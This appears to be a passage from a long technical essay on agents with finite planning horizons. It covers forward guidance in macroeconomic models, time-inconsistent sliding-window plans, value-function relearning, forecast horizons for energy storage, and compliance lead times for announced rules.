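It is hard to believe that a promise about interest rates could raise output by 65% at once. The model gives equally strange results for a cut that lasts only one quarter. An immediate cut of one percentage point raises output today by 0.25%, but announcing the same cut five years ahead raises output today by 0.96%, and announcing it ten years ahead raises it by 6.7%. An article from the Cato Institute calls this feature of the standard models utterly unrealistic.

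Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, compared the predictions of standard models with surveys of professional forecasters. Forward guidance raised the forecasters' expectations of output and inflation, but the effect was 28 times smaller for output and 8 times smaller for inflation than the models predict.

This evidence counts against unlimited foresight in its simplest form, but it does not show that people have short planning windows. Del Negro and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which new generations continually replace old ones. McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson propose another, summarised by the think tank Bruegel. In their model, households can neither insure against losing income nor borrow freely, so they keep precautionary savings and respond less to interest rates far in the future. People would also respond less if they doubted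 the central bank's promises.

The length of an agent's planning horizon matters much less when the central bank is free to react. If the bank raises interest rates strongly enough as inflation and output rise, each additional quarter in the horizon adds less to the predicted response than the one before. Woodford shows that a long finite horizon then gives almost the same result as unlimited foresight. The horizon therefore matters most when the effects of a distant change would build up as one works backward to the present.

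If a central bank promises to fix the interest rate forever, a model with unlimited foresight has many solutions. In the solution that economists often select, a permanently low rate reduces inflation immediately, although promising the same rate for ten years would increase it enormously. Woodford's finite-horizon model has only one solution, in which both promises raise inflation today by the same amount. However, he does not trust this result for the distant future, because households would not keep an outdated value function forever.

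### Populations with mixed horizons

If people have different horizons, the sharp cutoff disappears from the total. In the mixture that Gust and colleagues fitted, where a share (1−ρ)ρ^j of households and firms has horizon j, the share that looks at least s quarters ahead is

$$(1-\rho)(\rho^s+\rho^{s+1}+\rho^{s+2}+\dots)=\rho^s$$

Only households and firms that plan at least s quarters ahead can respond to a change s quarters away, so the change has a weight of ρ^s in the total response. Gust and colleagues derive this weight for a change in the real interest rate. At ρ = 0.5, which is close to their baseline estimate, a change four quarters away has 6% of the weight of a present one, and a change eight quarters away has 0.4%. In the standard model, ρ equals 1 and a change in the real rate has the same weight at every distance. The weight at long distances is very sensitive to ρ. At ρ =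 0.69, the weight at eight quarters is about thirteen times as large as at ρ = 0.5.

The weight ρ^s is exact only if expected inflation does not change. A household at the edge of its window considers that quarter's interest rate, but not the inflation that will reduce the real value of its savings the following quarter. Gust and colleagues' equation therefore has a second term, through which higher expected inflation reduces spending even when real interest rates stay the same. They describe this as a form of money illusion.

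With the values used for the table, a one-year promise raises output by 0.47% in a population with ρ = 0.5, and a permanent promise raises it by only 0.51%. Almost all of the response comes from the first year of the promise, because few people look further ahead.

A weight of 0.4% can describe a population in which every firm makes 0.4% of the full adjustment, or one in which one firm in 250 makes the full adjustment and the rest do nothing. Total spending may be the same in both, so a central bank may not need to know which population it faces, but a regulator who wants every factory to comply by a certain date does, because in the second population almost no factories have started. The average also can't be used to predict what a particular agent will do.

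The response can also depend on whether the same firms always have the short horizons. Woodford requires only that the overall shares stay constant, so a firm could have a horizon of 0 this quarter and 6 the next. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the regulator announces the rule well in advance. If each firm's horizon is permanent, half of the firms will have considered the date by the quarter before it arrives. If each firm draws a new horizon every quarter, 71% will have considered it at least once by then. This difference matters for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as buying a new furnace, because looking far enough ahead in one quarter may be enough for a firm to act. It doesn't change total spending when people decide again every quarter how much to spend.

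A promise can also affect short-sighted households that have not considered it. If far-sighted households spend more today, short-sighted ones earn more than they expected and begin the next quarter with extra savings. The far-sighted ones earn less than they expected, because they assumed that everyone would look as far ahead as they do. Woodford shows that in his linear approximation the effects of these surprises on total spending cancel out, though the surprises still change how individual households behave.

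### Assuming that the last forecast will last

Unlike Woodford's households, Islah and Light's agents maximise their rewards over the whole future, but they assume that conditions stay constant after the N periods they can forecast. In an *N-bounded foresight equilibrium* (N-BFE), each agent makes the best choices given its forecasts, those choices determine how the distribution of wealth changes, and the forecasts match that distribution for the next N periods. The agents may be wrong about later periods.

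The two approaches give the same starting date for a response but can differ greatly on its size. Suppose the factory facing the levy of 10 per step from step 60 looks 20 steps ahead and discounts with γ = 0.95. At step 40, a factory with a stale value function counts only the payment at step 60, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. A factory that assumes conditions at step 60 will last forever counts all later payments too, for a discounted total of 72. The second estimate is correct from step 40 onwards if the levy is permanent, but it is 20 times too high if the levy lasts only one step.

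An analyst needs to know both the length of the agent's window and what the agent assumes about the time after it. Islah and Light use the last forecast for this assumption in their simulations, but note that agents could instead assume an average of conditions along the way, which would give a weaker response.

In a standard model of an economy that alternates between good and bad times, agents who can foresee a fluctuation adjust their savings in advance, which makes total capital vary more. The standard deviation of average capital was 0.265 with no foresight, 0.324 with one period and 0.377 with two. An approximation to full foresight gave 0.483, so two periods produced 78% of that variation. At first, longer foresight also made agents' forecasts less accurate, because their own reactions made the economy harder to predict. The errors must eventually shrink as foresight becomes complete.

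### Why a sliding-window agent abandons its plans

At step 39, the factory's best plan was to keep its old furnace until the end of its window at step 59. At step 44, it bought a new one. It had received no news in between, but its window had moved forward and now included the levy. If a regulator had asked for the factory's investment plans at step 30, an honest answer would not have included a new furnace.

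An agent is *time-consistent* if it would still choose its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent is time-consistent in every environment only if the weights it gives to future rewards keep the same proportions as time passes. Geometric discounting and a fixed end satisfy this condition, but a sliding window does not. For example, an agent that looks k = 2 steps ahead and values nothing later gives step 3 no weight at step 0 but full weight at step 1.

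Lattimore and Hutter also mention a well-known inconsistency in people. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. An agent with a 30-day window changes its mind in the opposite direction. It first prefers the $100, because the $110 is outside its window, but 30 days later it would rather wait for the $110. So a present-biased factory may sincerely plan to comply with a rule and then put off complying, while a sliding-window factory may plan to ignore the rule and then comply. Comparing an agent's earlier plans with its later behaviour can help distinguish the two.

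When V is correct, the length of the window does not matter, so a sliding window need not cause inconsistency until an announcement makes V out of date. An agent that has kept to its plans for years may then start to abandon them, so its past reliability is a poor guide to its behavior after the announcement.

The problem is also small if the agent discounts and its window is long. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss from changing plans is limited by how much the agent's weights change from one step to the next. With γ = 0.95, only 0.6% of the total weight lies beyond the first 100 steps, so ignoring everything after that usually does little harm, though an extremely large distant loss could still matter.

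Abandoning a plan can even be better than following it. Cohen and Elliott (2009), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, describe an investor who looks two periods ahead and can hold an asset for up to three. In the first period, the asset gains 1 or loses 0.1, with equal chances. In the second, it gains 0.1 or loses 10, and in the third it gains 100 or loses 0.1. The investor initially plans to sell after one period to avoid the possible loss of 10. One period later, the investor can see the possible gain of 100 and keeps the asset. Adjusted for risk, the original plan was worth 0.19, while holding the asset was worth −2.49 over the first two periods but 0.47 over all three.

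Cohen and Elliott prove that such revisions never make the investor worse off over the whole period, on the same risk-adjusted scale, if the investor can always sell everything at the horizon at no cost. The proof assumes a final date, so the agent that always waits for a larger reward and never collects one is not a counterexample. With a final date, that agent would collect the largest reward at the last step. The guarantee fails when decisions involve commitments beyond the horizon, and Cohen and Elliott say that an investor must then consider the longer term. Factory owners often make such commitments. An owner who overhauls an old furnace shortly before a ban comes within the planning horizon cannot recover the cost of the overhaul when the plan changes.

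### An agent that foresees its own changes of mind

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly predicts its own actions. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent could try to predict them correctly by treating its future selves as other players in a game, each with its own weights, and working backwards from what the last one would do.

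In their example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now or continue. If it continues, it gets 1 now and then chooses between a quick option, which gives 3 at the second step, and a slow option, which gives 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. Its present weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, continuing to the slow option is worth 9, and continuing to the quick option is worth 5. An agent that trusts its plan will continue, expecting 9. But at the second step its weights on the remaining steps are 3 and 1, so it will choose the quick option, which is now worth 9 against 6 for the slow one. An agent that foresees this takes the 4 immediately. It would also give up as much as 1 unit of value to bind its future self to the slow option.

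Lattimore and Hutter prove that in their setting there is always a set of choices from which no future self wants to deviate, but there may be several. The agent that waits for ever has two such sets, one where it collects at every odd step and one where it collects at every even step. Either would end the waiting, but an observer who knows the agent's window and rewards still could not be certain which one it would follow.

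An agent that foresees its own change of mind in this way may comply much earlier, or prevent itself from complying at all. Suppose the factory's managers know that they will buy the new furnace at step 44 for 42 if they still have the old one. At step 43 they would rather buy it for 41.5, and at step 42, knowing this, they would rather buy it for 41. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so they buy the furnace at step 0 for 20, although their window still covers only 20 steps. But if they could sign a binding contract at step 0 never to replace the old furnace, they would pay anything less than 20 for it, because at that point they care about the cost of the purchase but not about the levy.

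The argument requires the managers to reason through 44 future decisions. Cohen and Elliott point out that an agent must consider everything up to tomorrow's horizon to predict tomorrow's choice. That horizon is one step further than today's, so the agent might as well plan that far today. Repeating this reasoning extends the horizon into the distant future. Cohen and Elliott therefore study investors who ignore their future changes of mind. Woodford's households avoid the problem by assuming that their horizon will shrink. An agent whose horizon is short because it cannot compute any further is unlikely to foresee its own revisions by calculation, although it might learn from experience that its plans rarely last. Lattimore and Hutter's solution better suits an agent that can see far ahead but cares only about the next few steps.

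## How a learned value function takes in a new rule

The predictions so far assume that the terminal value function, V, does not change after the announcement. This is reasonable for a brief rule change. After a permanent change, the agent's planning window eventually falls entirely under the new rule, but V still comes from experience of the old one. The agent then plans as if the old rule will return as soon as the window ends.

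### Planning for a return to the old rules

Suppose the earlier factory, with k = 20 and γ = 0.95, can replace its old furnace at any time for 150. If it keeps the old furnace, it will owe a levy of 10 per step from step 60. At step 60, the endless stream of payments has a discounted cost of 200, so the factory should buy the new furnace. But its window contains only 21 payments, with a discounted cost of 132, and its stale value function V assigns the two furnaces equal value after that. The factory therefore keeps the old furnace. At step 61 its window again contains 21 payments, so it makes the same choice. If V never changes, the factory will pay the levy forever.

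Woodford's households behave the same way when a central bank promises to hold the interest rate below normal permanently. In the forward guidance table, households with k = 3 spent 1.03% more than normal in the first quarter. With the same parameter values, they plan to spend 0.76%, 0.50% and 0.25% above normal in the next three quarters, because they use V to value their savings as if interest rates and inflation were about to return to normal. But they make the first quarter's decision again every quarter, so the planned decline never happens.

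Since Woodford doubts that this would last, he lets households and firms revise their value functions.

### The updating rule

An agent cannot learn V just by recording what happened after each situation. Apart from the gaps in its experience, the value of a situation depends on rewards over an unlimited future, which nobody ever finishes observing. Woodford's households use their own plans instead. Each time a household plans, it calculates how well it expects to do from its present position, and it can repeat the calculation for any other amount of savings. It then moves V part of the way towards the result:

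$$V_{t+1}(s)=g\,V^{\text{est}}_t(s)+(1-g)\,V_t(s)$$

Here $V^{\text{est}}_t(s)$ is the estimate from the current plan, and the *gain*, g, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the agent learns.

But the new estimate still relies on the old value function. It sums the rewards inside the window and adds the old V for the state at the window's edge, discounted by γ^(k+1). For k = 5 and γ = 0.99, the old V is multiplied by about 0.94.

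The speed of relearning follows from some simple arithmetic, which is not Woodford's own. Suppose the agent keeps to a fixed policy, its situation no longer changes, and V is too high by an amount e. The plan counts the rewards inside the window correctly, so the new estimate is too high by only γ^(k+1)e. After the update, the error in V is

$$g\gamma^{k+1}e+(1-g)e=\left[1-g\left(1-\gamma^{k+1}\right)\right]e$$

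Each update therefore shrinks the error by the factor in square brackets. The table gives the number of updates needed to halve the error when g = 0.1.

| Planning horizon | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 693 | 138 |
| k = 5 | 118 | 26 |
| k = 20 | 36 | 10 |
| k = 50 | 17 | 7 |

A short window thus hurts the agent in two ways, by making it rely more on V and by slowing its correction of V. A patient agent also relearns more slowly, because its V has to account for more of the distant future. The product g(1−γ^(k+1)) also appears in *Inflation Expectations with Finite Horizon Planning* (Gust, Herbst and López-Salido, 2024), where it is the effective gain in firms' beliefs about inflation.

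The factory now learns with g = 0.1. Its first levy payment enters the window at step 40, and from then on each plan adds some of the levy's cost to V. By step 60, V's estimate of the levy's cost is 76. This is far below 200, but it is enough to make the factory buy the new furnace on the day the levy starts, because the factory now counts 132 for the payments in its window and 0.34 × 76 = 26 for later ones, a total of 158.

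A factory with k = 5 first sees the levy at step 55, and its window never contains more than 53 of the cost. It buys the furnace at step 98, after paying the levy 38 times for a total of 380, more than twice the furnace's price. With a fixed value function, neither factory would have bought a furnace.

The example also shows that an agent that learns from its plans can begin to change V before a rule takes effect, once the date enters its window. A longer notice period would not have helped either factory, because the announcement did not change V before then.

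The table gives the number of updates, which may differ from the number of steps. A program that can simulate the new rule may run thousands of updates between two real decisions, while a firm that reviews its investments once a year makes only one update between reviews.

### Underreaction followed by over-extrapolation

In the furnace example, V approaches the correct value without overshooting it. But if a change is temporary, V may still be adjusting to it after it has faded, and the agent will then overreact.

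Gust and colleagues (2024) work this out for firms that set prices and forecast inflation after a rise in demand. Suppose the rise shrinks by a tenth each quarter. At first, firms forecast too little inflation, because they leave out the part of the rise beyond their window and V has not yet changed. V then rises as inflation continues. Much later, the rise in demand has mostly faded, but V still reflects the earlier inflation, so firms forecast too much.

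V affects the forecasts more than actual prices. A firm forecasting next quarter's inflation assumes, as Woodford's households do, that everyone will plan one quarter less far ahead next quarter than they do now. V therefore has a weight of γ^k in the firm's forecast but only γ^(k+1) in next quarter's actual prices.

With a gain of 0.25, firms with k = 12 switch from underreaction to overreaction after 14 quarters, and firms with k = 1 switch after 28. Without learning, they underreact the whole time.

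American professional forecasters show a similar reversal, underreacting at first and overreacting later, according to a study by Angeletos, Huo and Sastry that Gust and colleagues use as a benchmark. A rival model, in which people update their information only occasionally, can explain the underreaction but not the overreaction. A one-quarter horizon fits the economic data alone slightly better than a one-year horizon, but it would make near-term forecast errors more predictable than they are in the surveys. A horizon of about a year fits both kinds of data well.

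The same pattern may help explain an exchange-rate puzzle. In the standard theory, investors cannot expect to profit from holding the currency with the higher interest rate, because exchange-rate movements should cancel the difference. In practice, doing so has earned predictable profits over short periods and predictable losses over longer ones. *Expectations and the UIP Puzzles when Foresight is Limited* (Na and Xie, 2024) models a small open economy whose households plan eight quarters ahead and learn with a gain of 0.14.

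When the foreign interest rate rises, the home currency loses value. Households at first underestimate the fall and later overestimate it. When Na and Xie switched off learning in the model, both the forecast errors and their reversal became much smaller. The model reproduces the pattern of profits and losses for Canada, although Na and Xie did not choose its parameters for that purpose. This is encouraging, but economists have other explanations for parts of the puzzle, including compensation for risk and investors who rarely adjust their portfolios.

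Na and Xie also prove that today's forecast for two quarters ahead generally differs from today's expectation of next quarter's forecast for the same quarter. Households plan with today's V and ignore that they will soon revise it. A sliding-window agent that is still learning may therefore abandon its plans because it has revised V, as well as because its window has moved.

For a rule with an end date, over-extrapolation means that the agent may keep responding after the rule ends. If the government abolished the levy after the factory with k = 5 had learned its cost, V would still include half of that cost 26 updates later. The factory would continue to undervalue old furnaces even though they were legal and levy-free.

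### When learning changes the thing to be learned

A single factory's beliefs do not affect the levy, but in an economy, what people learn changes how they act, which changes the conditions they are learning about. The permanently low interest rate is an extreme case.

In any steady state, the interest rate equals inflation plus a real rate that depends on households' patience, so a permanently lower interest rate requires lower inflation. For this reason, the standard model predicts that a promise of low rates forever reduces inflation. Woodford agrees that this steady state exists but shows that the economy in his model would never reach it.

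The low rate raises spending and inflation immediately. When households next plan, they find additional savings less valuable than V implied, because they are already spending more and inflation will erode what they save. They revise V, save less and spend more. Firms also adjust their own value functions to the higher inflation and raise prices further. Because the nominal rate is fixed, higher inflation also lowers the real rate. Each revision of V moves the economy further from the steady state, and inflation accelerates until the central bank gives up the policy.

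Other economists had found the same instability in models where people learn only from the past. Woodford's version is more surprising because his households know about the policy and account for it correctly within their windows. Learning corrects V reliably when the new rule has a fixed cost, as the levy does, but it may not when the cost depends on everyone's response, as it would if a ban on old furnaces changed the price of new ones.

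*Optimal Monetary Policy with Uncertain Private Sector Foresight* (Gust, Herbst and López-Salido, 2025) studies a less extreme case in which the central bank can still change interest rates. Firms' long-run beliefs about inflation are a weighted average of past inflation, so a period of high inflation can pull those beliefs away from the central bank's target for a long time. The economist Marvin Goodfriend called such episodes "inflation scares". The drift matters most when planning windows are short, because firms that plan over the whole future do not use V.

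With the paper's gain of 0.12 for firms and its discount factor of 0.99875 per quarter, the formula above implies that half of the drift would remain after about 230 years if all firms planned four quarters ahead and demand stayed at its normal level. Real firms surely adjust faster, but recovery in the model is so slow that the central bank cannot wait for beliefs to correct themselves. It has to restrain demand so that firms experience lower inflation.

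The best policy in the model is to do this early, before high inflation has had much effect on V. Gust and colleagues tested this in simulations based on the Federal Reserve's projections of March 2023, when inflation was well above target. A central bank that ignored the drift did 22% to 35% worse on the paper's measure of losses, which combines deviations of inflation and output from their targets. The best policy set interest rates about 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points higher during 2023. These gains assume that firms learn as they do in the model, so they support the direction of the advice more than its size.

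The same reasoning applies to a regulator considering a period of lax enforcement after a rule takes effect. Short-sighted firms would learn during that period that violations go unpunished, and the regulator would later have to undo that learning.

### Planning further ahead when the value function looks wrong

An agent might also respond to a poor value function by relying on it less. In *Inflation Uncertainty and Endogenous Planning Horizons* (Gust, Herbst and López-Salido, 2026), each firm chooses how far ahead to plan when it sets a price. The firm starts with a horizon of k = 0 and adds one quarter at a time until it judges that another would not improve its price enough to justify the effort.

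Firms in this model plan about four quarters ahead on average, but further when a large and persistent disturbance moves inflation away from what V implies. The 2025 paper provides some support for this. It estimates that about half of American households and firms had short horizons during the high inflation before the early 1980s, and nearly all did afterwards. The estimate allowed only two horizons, 4 and 32 quarters, so it cannot show how far ahead people planned.

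After a new rule takes effect, a firm that chooses its horizon this way may therefore lengthen its window and relearn faster than the table suggests. Before then, the method works badly. If a levy starts in 60 steps and nothing else is changing, planning one more step doesn't change the firm's decision, so it stops planning well short of the levy. With a distant deadline, the benefit of looking further first falls and then rises, and Gust and colleagues acknowledge that the firm can stop too soon in such cases.

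### Learning from repeated announcements

A value function could respond on the day of an announcement only if its inputs include announced rules and the agent has experienced similar announcements that the authorities carried out. Without that experience, the function will not have learned to use the input. If the inputs leave out announced rules, training averages the agent's experience of earlier announcements with its experience of all other situations.

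Suppose the factory's V has an input that records whether the government has announced a levy, and that V averages past outcomes. If eight of the last ten announced levies took effect, each costing the factory 200, V's estimate of the next levy's cost will be 160 as soon as the government announces it. If only two took effect, the estimate will be 40. When a government often postpones its rules, firms therefore learn to take its next announcement less seriously, even if it intends to carry that one out.

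V also needs a clock to distinguish a levy that starts tomorrow from one that starts in 60 steps, and with a clock, learning takes much longer under Woodford's updating rule. During the first announcement, the factory with k = 20 learns only about the last 20 steps before the levy, when its window contains a payment. During the second, it can learn about situations up to 41 steps before the levy, because its window now reaches situations it has already learned are costly. It can't respond with 60 steps to go until the third announcement, and that response is very weak. With k = 5, it couldn't respond that early until the eleventh. Few governments announce that many similar levies, although a program could rehearse them in simulation.

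Agents might avoid this slow process by believing what the announcer says about the long run. Xavier Gabaix makes this assumption in his model of a permanent change in interest rates, where the central bank's guidance directly shifts people's beliefs about future inflation. The economy can then reach the new steady state that Woodford's households never reach. Woodford objects that people would have to hold these beliefs even while their own experience contradicted them. His objection is weaker for a levy or a ban, because once the rule takes effect, experience will confirm what the government said.

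## Checking whether a late start still allows compliance

A short-sighted agent can ignore an announced rule for a long time and still comply with it if it can comply quickly and loses nothing by waiting. Whoever sets the date therefore needs to know whether the rule gives the agent any reason to act differently today, and whether the agent will have enough time to comply once it starts responding.

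### Whether anything later could change today's decision

A planning window is a *forecast horizon* if nothing that happens after it could change the agent's present decision. *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for forecast horizons, designed for owners of batteries and other energy stores, who buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. An owner might plan 72 hours ahead, commit only to the first 24, and then plan again.

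Prices after hour 72 can affect the plan only by changing how much energy is worth having in the store at that point. The test therefore finds the best plan twice, once with the store ending the window as empty as possible and once with it ending as full as possible. If both plans leave the same amount of energy in the store after 24 hours, the window is a forecast horizon.

The test works because, as Prat and colleagues prove, every final level between the extremes has a best plan that stays between the two extreme plans at every hour. If the extreme plans meet at hour 24, this plan must pass through the same point, so the owner does not need to forecast prices beyond the window. If the two plans cannot be made to meet, some possible later prices would make the owner regret the first day's decisions.

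Prat and colleagues applied the test to four storage systems, using Danish electricity prices from September to December 2024. The shortest forecast horizon varied from day to day. For the two fast systems, which fill in 12 hours, it was often above 48 hours, a commonly used window. For the two slow systems, which take 56 hours to fill, it was always well above 48 hours and reached 410 hours. The table compares the three-month profits from different planning methods. Under the "fixed level" method, each plan covers one day and ends with the store back at its starting level.

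| Storage system | Fixed level | 2-day window | 5-day window | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | €35.11 | €40.82 | €40.85 | €40.85 |
| Fast, low efficiency | €10.58 | €16.99 | €18.01 | €18.04 |
| Slow | €37.80 | €53.36 | €59.08 | €59.23 |
| Slow, with leakage | −€10.86 | €20.79 | €40.69 | €40.76 |

With a two-day window, the leaking store lost 49% of its profit. The efficient fast store lost almost nothing, although two days often failed the test for that store too. Failing the test shows only that some later prices could make today's decision wrong. In one case, a 90-hour window failed and Prat and colleagues could guarantee only that the loss would be below €64.74, but the actual loss was zero.

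A store's speed sets a minimum length for its forecast horizon, but the actual length also depends heavily on the order of the prices. For one day on which the fast store needed a horizon of 88 hours, Prat and colleagues rearranged the prices after the first 24 hours. The required horizon became 36 hours with those prices in rising order, 74 in falling order and 91 in random order.

A forecast horizon may not exist. Suppose a half-full battery can fully charge or discharge in one hour and loses 10% of the energy each way. Electricity costs €100 per unit now and will cost €90 in every later hour. If the battery must end empty, the owner should sell now, at the higher price. If it must end full, the owner should keep the energy, because replacing each unit sold would mean buying 1.23 units later for €111. The two plans differ in the first hour however long the window is. A rule requiring full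 batteries on some date, however distant, would therefore give this owner a reason not to sell today.

*On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (Ofoe, Wang and Wu, 2025) uses a different test, which checks whether replanning a battery's schedule every hour leads to the same decisions as planning with all prices known for three months. For a battery that leaks 1% of its energy per hour, a 60-hour window was enough. For a more efficient battery without leakage, no window up to 88 hours reproduced every decision. Ofoe and colleagues explain that this battery has many schedules that are almost equally profitable, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the owner lost money. They also object that the test by Prat and colleagues could reject a good window when there are several best plans. However, the theorem requires only that one best plan for each end state agree,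 and the algorithm searches for such a pair.

Discounting makes forecast horizons easier to find. *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) presents a classical result for problems with a limited number of states and actions, fixed rules and a discount factor below 1. For any terminal value function, V, there is a planning horizon beyond which the agent's first action is always optimal for an agent with unlimited foresight. Each step added to the horizon shrinks the effect of errors in V, until they are too small to make a worse action look best. Without discounting, this can fail. Because the result assumes fixed rules, a horizon that was long enough before an announcement may also be too short afterwards.

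### An agent with twenty contracts

Suppose an agent holds 20 contracts and can close one a day. Each open contract earns 1 a day. Under a newly announced rule, from day 60 onwards the agent will pay 100 each day for every contract open at the start of that day. The agent does not discount. Before the announcement, it could choose correctly by looking only at the present day, because an open contract always earned more than a closed one.

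To apply the test over a window that ends just before day 60, we compare the plan that leaves all 20 contracts open with the plan that leaves as few open as possible. Both plans keep every contract open on day 10, because an agent that wants none left on day 60 can wait until day 40 to start closing them. No rule that begins on day 60, however severe, is therefore a reason to close a contract on day 10. The plans first differ on day 40, and an agent with full foresight closes its contracts on days 40–59.

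The *lead time* is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a compliant state from its current state. Here it is 20 days, which is also the shortest planning horizon (k = 20) that passes the test. With that horizon, any deadline the agent can't yet see is more than 20 days away, so the agent can wait one more day and still have time to comply.

The two numbers can differ when waiting has a cost. The factory in the earlier example could still comply after a late start because it could replace its furnace in a single step, but it paid more because the price rose while it ignored the levy.

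### Comparing lead time with the planning horizon

Suppose the agent with 20 contracts has k = 5 and gives the contracts no value after its window. It first sees the cost on day 55, closes five contracts by the end of day 59 and still has 15 open on day 60. It keeps closing one a day, so the violation totals 15 + 14 + … + 1 = 120 contract-days. By starting 15 days later than an agent with full foresight, it earns an extra 300 but pays 12,000.

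An outdated value function delays the start further. If V is still 250 for each open contract, as if the contract had 250 more days of earnings, the agent will close a contract only when closing it saves more than 250 within the window. On day 56, the window contains two days of costs, or 200 per contract. On day 57, it contains three days, or 300 per contract, so the agent starts closing contracts then and has 17 open on day 60.

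If V assigns each contract a value of 600, the agent doesn't start closing contracts. Closing one can save at most 500 within the window, because the present day's cost is already due and only five days remain. The agent keeps all 20 contracts until it has relearned their value.

| Planning horizon | Stale value per contract | First closure | Open on day 60 | Contract-days of violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
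| Unlimited | None | Day 40 | 0 | 0 |
| k = 10 | 0 | Day 50 | 10 | 55 |
| k = 5 | 0 | Day 55 | 15 | 120 |
| k = 5 | 250 | Day 57 | 17 | 153 |
| k = 5 | 600 | After relearning | 20 | 20 more each day until relearning |

If n contracts are still open on the effective date, the total violation is n(n+1)/2 contract-days, which grows roughly with the square of n. An agent that starts five days too late has 15 contract-days of violation, compared with 120 for one that starts 15 days too late.

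In this example, an agent without a stale value function complies if k is at least as long as the lead time. An agent with a stale value of 250 needs a k of at least 22, because two more days of costs must enter the window before it acts. With a stale value of 600, it needs at least 26. It is therefore safer to compare the lead time with the distance at which the agent begins to act, measured in tests like those described earlier, than with k.

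The check also has to use the lead time that will apply when the agent starts, because an agent that cannot see the date has no reason to keep its lead time short. If the agent with k = 5 had signed ten more contracts by day 55, it would need 30 days to close them all. It would have 25 open on day 60, and the violation would be 325 contract-days. A 50% increase in contracts would make the violation almost three times as large.

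Delays make a precise lead time misleading too. If each attempt to close a contract has a one-in-ten chance of failing, an agent that starts on day 40 has a 12% chance of finishing on time, compared with 97% if it starts on day 35. Whoever sets the date should allow enough lead time that the agent will very probably finish on time, because a lead time based on the average completion time would leave it late about half the time.

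### Europe's carbon budget

*Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini, 2024) compares planning horizons and lead times in a model of European electricity and heating from 2022 to 2050. The model's planner has a total budget of 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and pays a heavy penalty for exceeding it. It has either full foresight or a four-year window, and can build new equipment either instantly or at a limited speed.

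Only the planner with both a four-year window and limited building speed exceeded the budget. It kept using fossil fuels in the first years because the end of the budget was outside its window. By the time the limit came within its window, it could no longer build replacements quickly enough, and it exceeded the budget by 26%. Removing either constraint, by allowing instant building or full foresight, was enough for the planner to comply.

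An industry that can build faster may also need less foresight. Ten years of foresight was enough across a wide range of building speeds. Four years was enough if all technologies could expand as fast as solar power had in the past, at up to 29% a year, compared with 13% for onshore wind. A regulator who can't change how far ahead an industry looks may therefore still be able to set a deadline the industry can meet, if the necessary equipment is quick to install.

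In this model, how fast the planner could build depended on how much it had built recently, so a planner that installed few wind turbines in the first years could install fewer later. The contract example leaves out this effect. If the agent had to learn to close contracts by closing them, a late start would reduce both the days left and the number of contracts it could close each day.

Compared with a planner with full foresight that could build instantly, the planner that failed had electricity costs €16 billion lower in 2024 but €137 billion higher in 2050. Its total cost over the period was 23% higher. Some of this difference comes from the building limits, which would have raised costs for a far-sighted planner too.

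Mannhardt and colleagues also argue that Europe has behaved like the short-sighted planner. Actual emissions from 2016 to 2021 were 9.5 billion tonnes, compared with 10.5 billion for a model planner with a short window and limited building speed, and 6.8 billion for one with neither restriction. The actual figure is closer to the short-sighted planner's, but the two planners differ in both foresight and building speed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap came from short-sightedness.

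Full foresight is not always a reliable standard. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a review of energy planning models, warns that short-sighted planning can lock in an undesirable system, but also that models with perfect foresight may rely on unrealistic "unicorn" expectations about the future.

### Choices that cannot be reversed

On day 41, an agent that still has all 20 contracts is not yet breaking the rule, but it has only 19 days left to close them, so it is certain to break the rule on day 60. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call such a state *irrecoverable*, meaning that the agent has not yet violated a constraint but every possible sequence of actions leads to a violation. Their example is a car moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The driver needs to look ahead only as far as the time it takes to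 stop, because a driver who can always stop in time can avoid hitting anything stationary.

Thomas and colleagues assume that there is some number of steps, H*, within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation. An agent that looks far enough ahead can then avoid irrecoverable states as well as violations. They also calculate how large a penalty has to be for an agent with unlimited foresight to avoid both. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ and the agent pays a penalty C at every step after a violation, it is enough that

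$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if a violation follows within 10 steps, and 151 if it may take 500. The required penalty grows because the agent discounts later penalties more. The formula does not help with an agent whose window ends before the violation.

Some choices are irreversible from the start. Suppose that on day 50, someone offers the agent with k = 5 another contract, which earns 1 a day but cannot be closed for 40 days. The agent's window ends on day 55, so it sees only the earnings and signs the contract. From day 60 to day 89 the contract costs 3,000, and the agent cannot close it. The agent would have needed k = 10 on day 50 to see any of this cost. If it could sign such a contract on any day, it would need a window nearly as long as the contract to be sure of seeing a cost before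 signing.

No fixed window is long enough for every possible date if the commitment is permanent. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes more generally that safe control can require knowing perfectly how a system behaves over arbitrarily long horizons.

When checking a date, it therefore helps to list the irreversible choices the agent will face between the announcement and the time it begins to respond. A factory that needs only a month to replace a furnace could still fail to comply with a ban that takes effect in two years if it signs a ten-year fuel contract next month, because its lead time may then become ten years.

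### Plans that lead to a dead end

Engineers who use model predictive control have studied this problem in detail, because their controllers often have limits they must never break. A controller has *recursive feasibility* if finding a plan that respects the limits now ensures that it can find one at every later step. Fink (2021), in *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control*, gives a simulated example in which this property fails. An object starts about 2.7 units from a boundary and moves towards it at a speed of 10. The controller can reduce the speed by at most 1 per step, so stopping the object takes ten steps, but the controller plans only five steps ahead.

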